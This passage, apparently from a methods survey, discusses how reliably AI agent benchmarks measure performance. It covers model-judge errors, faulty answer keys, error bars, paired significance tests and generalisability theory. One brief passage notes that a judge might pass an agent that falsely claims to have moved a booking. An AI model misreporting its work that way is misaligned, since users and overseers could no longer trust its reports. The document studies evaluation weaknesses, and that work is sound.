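A single rater may also find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual instruction to choose one option hides this. Suppose raters split evenly over whether "shout if that's wrong" is a clarification. The recorded ratings would be the same whether half were sure that it is and half that it isn't, or all of them would accept either verdict and picked one arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that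 such forced choices are not enough to determine which verdicts raters found reasonable, unless the instructions specify what to do in doubtful cases. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable.

If the instructions can't settle every case, one recommendation is to let raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable and record the share who ticked each one. The tester can then decide how to score a transcript that 80% of raters found acceptable and 50% found unacceptable. A company worried about wrong bookings might count it as a failure.

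The way people give their ratings also affects which model judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 30% worse in use than judges chosen with the tick-all-that-apply method. For toxic comments, the best judge, Mistral Small, ranked seventh of eight under the usual forced-choice method. However, the researchers had no tick-all-that-apply ratings from people, so they reconstructed them from existing forced choices under a range of assumptions about how people resolve doubt. The 30% figure therefore shows how much forced choice could reduce the chosen judge's performance, and the typical reduction may be much smaller.

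Other researchers have tried to predict the disagreement itself. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) used four datasets. One task was to predict the full spread of labels for an item, and another was to predict which label a particular rater would choose. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict individual raters' labels from examples, then combined the predictions into a spread, with competitive results.

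A clarification test could preserve the spread of human answers in a similar way. If 60% of people would have asked about "Friday" and 40% would have assumed the coming Friday, the answer key could give 0.6 points for asking and 0.4 for going ahead. An agent that went ahead would then score only 0.2 points less than one that asked.

### Checking a model judge against people

To validate a model judge, testers have people rate a sample of the same outputs, then compare the verdicts. Overall agreement can hide a judge's failure to reject bad outputs. If 95% of the replies are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time but rejects none of the bad replies. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. LIFT-Bench's judge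 accepted 45 of the 78 replies that people had rejected, so its specificity was only 42%.

Model judges also tend to be biased towards longer answers, the answer they read first in a pair, and text from their own family of models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found judges that credited agents with work they hadn't completed, and others that scored only the final answer. Such judges might pass an agent that writes "I've moved your booking" even if the booking hasn't changed.

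The same judge can also change its verdict from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge the same material three times with the same prompt. The models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source and, in the benchmark MT-Bench, chose the better of two conversations. The last three columns below compare the judges with people on the summaries, using the average of sensitivity and specificity.

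| Judge | Alpha with itself, summaries | Alpha with itself, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Turning off random sampling stops most of the variation but doesn't make the judge more accurate, whereas a majority vote over three runs improved accuracy slightly. Scores may still vary without random sampling, as GPT-4o mini's did in *MÖVE* at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

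Some newer judges are much more consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of the items the same score across three runs. But the alpha between the study's two judges was only 0.63, so a judge can be highly consistent and still apply a different standard from another judge.

Agreement also depends on what the judge rates. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) tested judges of agent transcripts over repeated runs and found an alpha of 0.93 for the agent's efficiency and 0.91 for its choice of tools, but lower values for the quality of its plan. In *MÖVE*, different judges reached an alpha of 0.68 when rating the factual correctness of answers to questions, and 0.55 when rating the factual correctness of summaries. They disagreed about as much on which outputs were better as on the scores, so one judge marking more harshly doesn't alone explain the disagreement.

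Unstable verdicts can change a benchmark's overall score. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on ComplexBench, a test of complex instructions, vary by up to 2% when the same judge marks the same outputs again. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated one set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Two runs would typically differ by less than that, but a developer who ran the benchmark once could have published either figure.

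### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

A judge's errors bias scores even when they are perfectly stable. If a model's true success rate is $\theta$, the judge's sensitivity is $q_1$ and its specificity is $q_0$, the judge passes a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of the outputs. The first term counts good outputs that it accepts, and the second counts bad outputs that it accepts by mistake.

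A judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity gives an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time a score of 83% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), and one that succeeds 50% of the time a score of 55%. This shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 28. With these error rates, the judge overstates true success rates below two thirds and understates those above.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

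$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This gives (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 90%, for the first agent and 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%, for the second.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the judge does better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the correction is very unstable. An error of one point in the judge's score changes the corrected result by 1.4 points when the denominator is 0.7, and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

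The tester also has to estimate both error rates from human-labelled outputs, which adds sampling error. The corrected estimate can come out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find similar pairs of review comments. If no pairs were similar, it would still flag 3.2% of them by mistake, so the researchers treat any flagged share below 3.2% as zero.

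The formula also requires the human labels to be right. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Where a transcript has several defensible verdicts, the formula estimates only what those particular raters would have said, including any choices they were forced to make between those verdicts.

The condition that fails most easily is that the judge must make errors at the same rates on the outputs it scores as on the labelled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when it is better at judging one model than another. Two judges scored answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. These are the results for one of them, Mistral Large, as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points:

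| Subject | True difference | Raw judge scores | Corrected, same error rates for both | Corrected, separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw scores put it well behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates more than doubled the mistake. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers: its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where guessing gives 1. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

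PPI++ starts from human labels for some of each model's own answers and refines the estimate with the judge's scores on the rest. It gives the judge little weight when the judge is inaccurate. It was the best of these methods in mathematics and the only one to get the direction of the difference right in biology, though it exaggerated the size.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the labelled sample contains a different share of good answers than the test does, whereas methods related to PPI++ can then become biased. They assume that the judge's error rates don't depend on whose answers it grades, but that assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test. Labelling a sample from each model is therefore safer when comparing models. Reusing one labelled sample saves money, but a tester can justify it only after checking that the judge's error rates are similar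 for both models.

If people have to label a sample anyway, the tester might do better to use only their labels. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both before its corrected result is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although the stronger judges came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test of replies to instructions, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

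### When the answer key is wrong

A program that compares an agent's result with a stored answer makes none of these errors of judgement, but the stored answer may be wrong. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also checked these tasks, by hand and with two language models, for answer keys that contradict the written policy, rely on data that the agent's tools don't return, or accept only one of several reasonable readings of the customer's request.

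Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and clearly improved calibration, but it didn't reliably improve consistency. To see why, suppose an agent handles a booking correctly in all five runs and states 90% confidence each time, but every run is marked as a failure because the answer key is wrong. The agent looks badly overconfident, but its outcome consistency is perfect, so a high consistency score isn't evidence that the answer key is right.

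Ambiguous rules affect consistency more than wrong answer keys do. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline policy in τ²-bench. One clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, and another lets every customer change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight. Trying this and refusing are both defensible, but the answer key accepts only one.

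Cao found seven airline tasks with gaps like this and ran three models four times on every task. Results varied 62% more between runs on the affected tasks than on the others. GPT-5 solved 32% of the affected tasks and 65% of the rest. Leaving out the affected tasks widened its lead over Kimi K2 Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The selection of tasks inflates these differences because Cao confirmed gaps only in tasks that an agent had failed at least once, so any task that every agent always solved counted as unaffected.

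The retail policy also had two gaps, but they did no harm because the tools blocked the disputed actions. For example, once an agent has modified an order, the system rejects any further changes.

A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. Its developers edited the customers' instructions or the answer keys but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the cabin-upgrade question now have opposite correct answers. A sentence in the policy would have settled both, and any future task that raises the same question.

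Other audits suggest that faulty marking is common. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 agent runs from four tool-use benchmarks, and the official verdict was wrong in 92 (18.5%). Some marking programs rejected correct work because the agent had done it in an unexpected way, and others accepted incomplete work. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined nine benchmarks that test decisions under a written policy. In one case, the answer key left out a rule that an amount can't fall below zero, and applying the rule changed 27 of 300 stored answers.

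A correct answer key can also give credit to an agent that does nothing. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench where the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, for instance because the agent should refuse the request. An agent that crashes also leaves the database unchanged. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, small models such as Qwen3.5-4B scored substantially lower once empty and malformed responses counted as failures.

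### What each remedy gives up

Narrower rubrics reduce disagreement because they leave less to the rater's taste. They can also reveal changes that a broad score hides. Zhou and Shbita describe a task in which models draw diagrams from written descriptions. Better prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's logic score from 67.7 to 80.6 but lowered its combined score over all criteria. But a rubric makes marking consistent partly by settling disputed cases in advance, and an easy rule may settle them badly, as counting question marks would.

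Using several raters keeps that flexibility and shows where they legitimately disagree, but it takes a lot of time. The expert review of 496 runs took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. Extra raters also don't help with a mistake they all share, such as misunderstanding the policy or, in a panel of model judges, preferring long answers.

Programs that check answers don't judge whether the content makes sense. Zhou and Shbita tested a mock model that always writes "AAA", and it scored 17.6 on IFEval, close to the 19.7 of GPT-2, a very early language model. Programs can also be too strict. *SpecGuard* (2026) examined 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests conflicted with the task description. In 15% of them, the disputed test checked behaviour that the description didn't specify or imply, so an agent could follow the description perfectly and still fail.

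When a benchmark stores hidden answers, as HiL-Bench by Trinh and colleagues does for its blockers, the judge only has to match a question to a stored fact, without deciding whether the question was useful. But sensible questions that the designers didn't foresee get no credit. If the hidden fact is the number of guests, an agent that asks about wheelchair access gets the same "irrelevant question" reply as one that asks about the weather.

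Testers can combine these methods so that each makes up for some of another's weaknesses. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a program first checks facts such as whether a calendar event exists. A model judge then rates only what code can't check, such as whether the agent explained itself well. The judge can't overrule a failed check, so a good run can fail if the program's check is wrong. The verdicts matched those of experts in 95.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the four benchmarks in the audit. The tasks were different and the researchers were testing their own design, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure how much the method helps.

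## How many tasks and runs a trustworthy score needs

Even with perfect marking, an agent's score depends partly on luck, both in which tasks were chosen and in how each run went. Testers can reduce the first kind of luck by adding tasks and the second by repeating runs, but the two don't help equally.

### Two sources of error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic calculation for language models, borrowing from experiment design in other sciences. It treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on that larger set. For $n$ tasks with $K$ runs each, it is

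$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nK}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ is the variance of the agent's success rate between tasks, which is large if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others. $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs of the same task, which is large if the agent solves many tasks about half the time. Suppose they are 0.15 and 0.06, which is consistent with an average success rate of 70%.

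| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | 250 | 5.7 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 5.5 points |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.2 points |

If a model scores 70% on 50 tasks run once each, the 95% interval is roughly 57% to 83%, or about two standard errors either way. Adding 150 runs on new tasks halves the standard error, while adding 200 runs on the original tasks barely reduces it.

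Treating 250 runs of 50 tasks as 250 independent results would give a standard error of 2.9 points, about half the true value. Lowering the temperature doesn't make the score more precise. Miller considers a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Always taking the more likely answer removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeating runs can no longer reduce it.

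The right formula also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only these 50 tasks matter, the task term drops out and the standard error with five runs each is 1.5 points. Most people who quote a benchmark score, however, mean accuracy on the wider population.

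The published error bars on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only reruns of the same tasks, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard's order is therefore much less certain than it looks, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

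### When consistency is what the test measures

More tasks can't replace repeated runs for measuring how consistent an agent is. In a single run, an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks gets about the same score and standard error as one with a 70% chance of solving each task.

In an example from NIST, the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results on any one question were more consistent in the table set, but the differences between questions were smaller in the fallacy set.

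A measure such as pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, needs at least three runs of each task. Beyond that minimum, adding tasks again helps more than adding runs. If the success rates of the agent above follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, its pass^3 is about 61%. With 50 tasks, increasing the runs per task from three to an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of that figure only from 6.9 to 6.1 percentage points.

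### Is 46% better than 42%?

On the 50 ambiguous tasks in CAR-bench, the in-car assistant benchmark by Kirmayr and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass^3 of 46% and GPT-5.2 had 42%. Each task either passes all three runs or doesn't, so the standard error of the first figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{50}} \approx 7.0 \text{ points}.$$

The second figure has almost the same error. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the 4-point lead would have a standard error of 9.9 points and a 95% interval from −15 to +23.

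Claude and GPT-5.2 attempted the same tasks, though, so a tester can compare them task by task. This paired comparison removes the luck of getting an easy or hard set, and it helps more when the models disagree on fewer tasks. Claude solved 23 tasks reliably and GPT-5.2 solved 21. If Claude solved the same 21 and two more, the standard error of its lead is only 2.8 points. If Claude alone solved ten tasks and GPT-5.2 alone solved eight, the standard error is 8.5 points. The headline scores are identical in both cases, which is a good reason to publish results for each task.

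McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the tasks on which the models differ. If $b$ tasks favour one model and $c$ favour the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 12 to 3 gives 5.4, which is significant. A split of 40 to 31 has the same net lead of nine but gives 1.1, which is not.

For Claude and GPT-5.2, even the most favourable split, 2 to 0, gives a test statistic of only 2. An exact version of the test is better for such small numbers. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss, so chance alone would produce a split as one-sided as 2 to 0 half the time. A split must be at least 6 to 0, a lead of 12 points on 50 tasks, to be significant under the exact test. Claude's five-task lead over GPT-5, which had a pass^3 of 36%, falls just short even if GPT-5 passed no task that Claude failed.

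The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses more of the data than McNemar's test. It ranks the tasks by how much the number of successful runs differs between the two systems, then checks whether the larger differences tend to favour one system. It counts an improvement from one successful run in three to two, which McNemar's test would leave out because the task still isn't reliably solved.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used both tests in their study of computer-use agents, and the results sometimes differed. When they clarified the instructions, Kimi 2.5 averaged 0.14 more successes per task, a significant increase, but its net gain of nine reliably solved tasks was not significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant net gain of 22 reliably solved tasks, but its average increase of 0.09 successes per task was not significant. A tester should therefore choose the main test before seeing the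 results.

### Several versions of one task

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but many of the benchmarks for these capabilities make several items from one original task. UnderSpecBench, for instance, has 2,208 prompts but only 69 underlying tasks. If an agent can't restart a certain service, it may fail all 32 versions of that task.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating related items as a group. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one model, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered standard error was 1.34, about three times as large. On MGSM, which has the same 250 math problems in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

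For groups of equal size, a textbook approximation shows how much information is left. With $m$ versions per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between results within a task, the data are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. If $\rho$ were 0.3 in UnderSpecBench, its 2,208 prompts would be worth about 214. CAR-bench has a milder form of the problem. Kirmayr and colleagues made its ambiguous and impossible tasks by modifying ordinary ones, so an average over all three types should group tasks that share an original.

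Clustering can also help the tester. To measure how much an agent's success drops when a dinner request omits the number of guests, the tester can compare the complete and incomplete versions of the same request. Because the versions are paired, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

### Repeated runs matter more in comparisons

Extra runs help more when two agents are compared on the same tasks than when one agent is scored alone. Pairing cancels much of the variation in task difficulty, which affects both agents, but leaves the random variation between runs. If two agents have the variances used earlier and their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference on 50 tasks is 5.5 points with one run per task and 3.3 with five, a reduction of 40%. The same extra runs reduced the standard error of a single agent's score by 12%.

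Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the second was usually less than half the first. Wang estimates how large a gap must be to reach significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a model with 50% accuracy:

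| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the rule may not hold for tests of clarification or compliance.

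Agents' scores vary a lot from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which implies a $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ of at least 0.11, nearly twice the value in the example above. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could easily come from this variation. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models, some of them close in accuracy, and found that single runs ranked them in a different order 29.3% of the time.

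A tester can work out in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, Miller's formula requires

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

tasks, where $\omega^2$ is the variance between tasks of the difference in the models' success rates, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their run variances. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no noise between runs. That figure contains a slip. Two sets of scores with a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with a variance of 1/12, and not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so the answer should be about 727. With a run variance of 1/6 for each model, also one of Miller's values, the number rises to about 3,600 with one run per question and 1,020 with ten.

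If the models disagreed on 30% of tasks, a tester would need about 1,460 ambiguous tasks instead of 50 to detect CAR-bench's 4-point gap in pass^3, and few agent benchmarks are that large.

### Generalisability theory

A score can depend on the wording of the prompt, the harness, the simulated user and the model judge, as well as on the tasks and runs. Testers can estimate the variance from each of these choices and from their combinations using generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests in 1972. They can then predict how reliable a different design would be before paying to run it.

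Its main measure is the generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between the things being ranked:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{real}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{real}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method with simulated data, in which three model judges grade 120 written requests using four wordings of one rubric. The real differences between the requests have a variance of 1.089. The error variance of a single rating has four parts: 0.154 from judges ranking the requests differently, 0.052 from wordings ranking them differently, 0.072 from combinations of judge and wording, and 0.108 from repeated runs. The coefficient is therefore 1.089/1.475, or 0.74.

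Repeating the rating five times reduces only the last part of the error and raises the coefficient to 0.78. Using two judges with two wordings each, for four ratings in total, raises it to 0.88. A tester who checked only whether one judge agreed with itself would have found an alpha of 0.91 or more and missed most of the error. Kishore also gave every judge a preference for longer replies, which inflated the coefficient.

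Real tests differ in where their noise comes from. Messing analysed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements between judges about particular items for 16.7%, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, but a design with 120 times the cost would cut it by only about 5% more.

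On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, so asking each question three times wasted most of the budget. Prompt wording contributed 2.7%, but Messing had excluded a wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Including it would have raised wording's share to 70%, because many replies were cut off before the checker could read an answer.

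For agents, the choice of harness may matter most. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including GAIA and τ-bench. The coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked complete systems (a model with its harness), but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the models alone and treated the harness as a source of error.

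An unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the models' coefficients by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153, because adding tasks doesn't show how a model would do in an untested harness. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, for instance, agreement between harnesses was estimated at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

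For ranking models over many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one raised the expected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost over US$47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that a more balanced selection would be about as reliable for $19,000. Fourteen tasks per benchmark would be enough for a coefficient of about 0.71 and would cost $8,144.

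### A reporting standard for ambiguity handling

Suppose a company wants to know whether office agents ask for missing information, such as the number of dinner guests, and proceed when nothing is missing. It writes 200 base tasks, each in an incomplete and a complete version. The agent passes the incomplete version if it asks about the missing item before acting, and the complete version if it finishes without asking a needless question.

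| Step | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Fix | The model version, harness, tools, instructions and sampling settings; the starting state of every task; the simulated user; the judge and its rubric; the main measure and statistical test |
| Repeat | Three runs of both versions of all 200 tasks, restoring the starting state each time |
| Vary | On 40 of the tasks, a second wording and a second simulated user, in every combination; a second judge for all the stored transcripts |
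| Publish | Both pass rates and both pass^3 scores, with standard errors grouped by base task; every result for every task; paired differences between agents; exclusions, dates and all configurations tried |

With the variances used earlier, the standard error is 2.9 points for each pass rate and at most 3.5 points for each pass^3 score. If two agents' success rates again have a correlation of 0.9, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points. The extra wording and simulated user can only help detect large effects. Kishore warns that even three or four levels give very uncertain variance estimates, so two levels can't give a precise one.

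Listing every configuration matters because a developer can try many and publish only whichever scored highest by luck. Messing estimates that if someone entered 27 equally good variants in a ranking based on 4,676 chatbot comparisons, with one judge and one prompt, the top scorer would gain an expected 56 rating points by chance. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the expected gain to 32 points.

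To estimate the total cost, we assume €1 per run, €100 to write and check each base task, and €40 an hour for human raters. We also assume that two people label 200 transcripts to check the judge, spending 11 minutes per run, as the experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study did.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks, once | 200 base tasks | €20,000 |
| Main test | 1,200 runs | €1,200 |
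| Second wording and simulated user | 720 runs | €720 |
| Repeat of 20 tasks at the end | 120 runs | €120 |
| Human labels | 73 hours | €2,900 |

The first agent costs about €25,000 to test and each further one about €5,000. (Judging the transcripts automatically adds a little more.) Since writing tasks is the largest expense, it can pay to run each one several times. For a single agent's score, the most efficient number of runs is

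$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}}$$

where $c_{\text{task}}$ is the cost of writing a task and $c_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of running it once, here €2 for both versions. That gives between four and five runs if the company tests one agent. If ten agents share the cost of writing, it falls to one or two, but pass^3 still requires three.

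### Models that change between measurements

This test may depend on three hosted models that their providers can update: the agent's model, the simulated user and the judge. The simplest precaution is to alternate runs of the two agents over the same days. Kishore recommends recording versions and dates, keeping the raw outputs, and using open-weight models where possible, since the tester can store an exact copy. Hsu and colleagues would also record the hosting platform and the agent's tools and permissions. The benchmark needs a version number too. Kirmayr and colleagues describe 240 CAR-bench tasks, while *Policy as Code* (2026), which tests a new harness on the benchmark, reports 254 public ones.

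The company repeats 20 tasks at the end to check for changes during the test. Because the tasks are the same, the two results should differ only by random variation between runs. With 120 runs each time and a run variance of 0.06, the difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a shift of more than about 6 points suggests something has changed.

To find out what changed, the tester can have the judge mark the old transcripts again. If the scores change more than they normally do when marking is repeated, the judge is at least part of the cause. The tester can also rerun an open-weight agent on the company's own servers, where a change in results would point to the simulated user or the environment. If neither set of scores changes, the hosted agent has probably changed. The company should then report the earlier and later runs separately, and rerun any agent it wants to compare with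 the new version.
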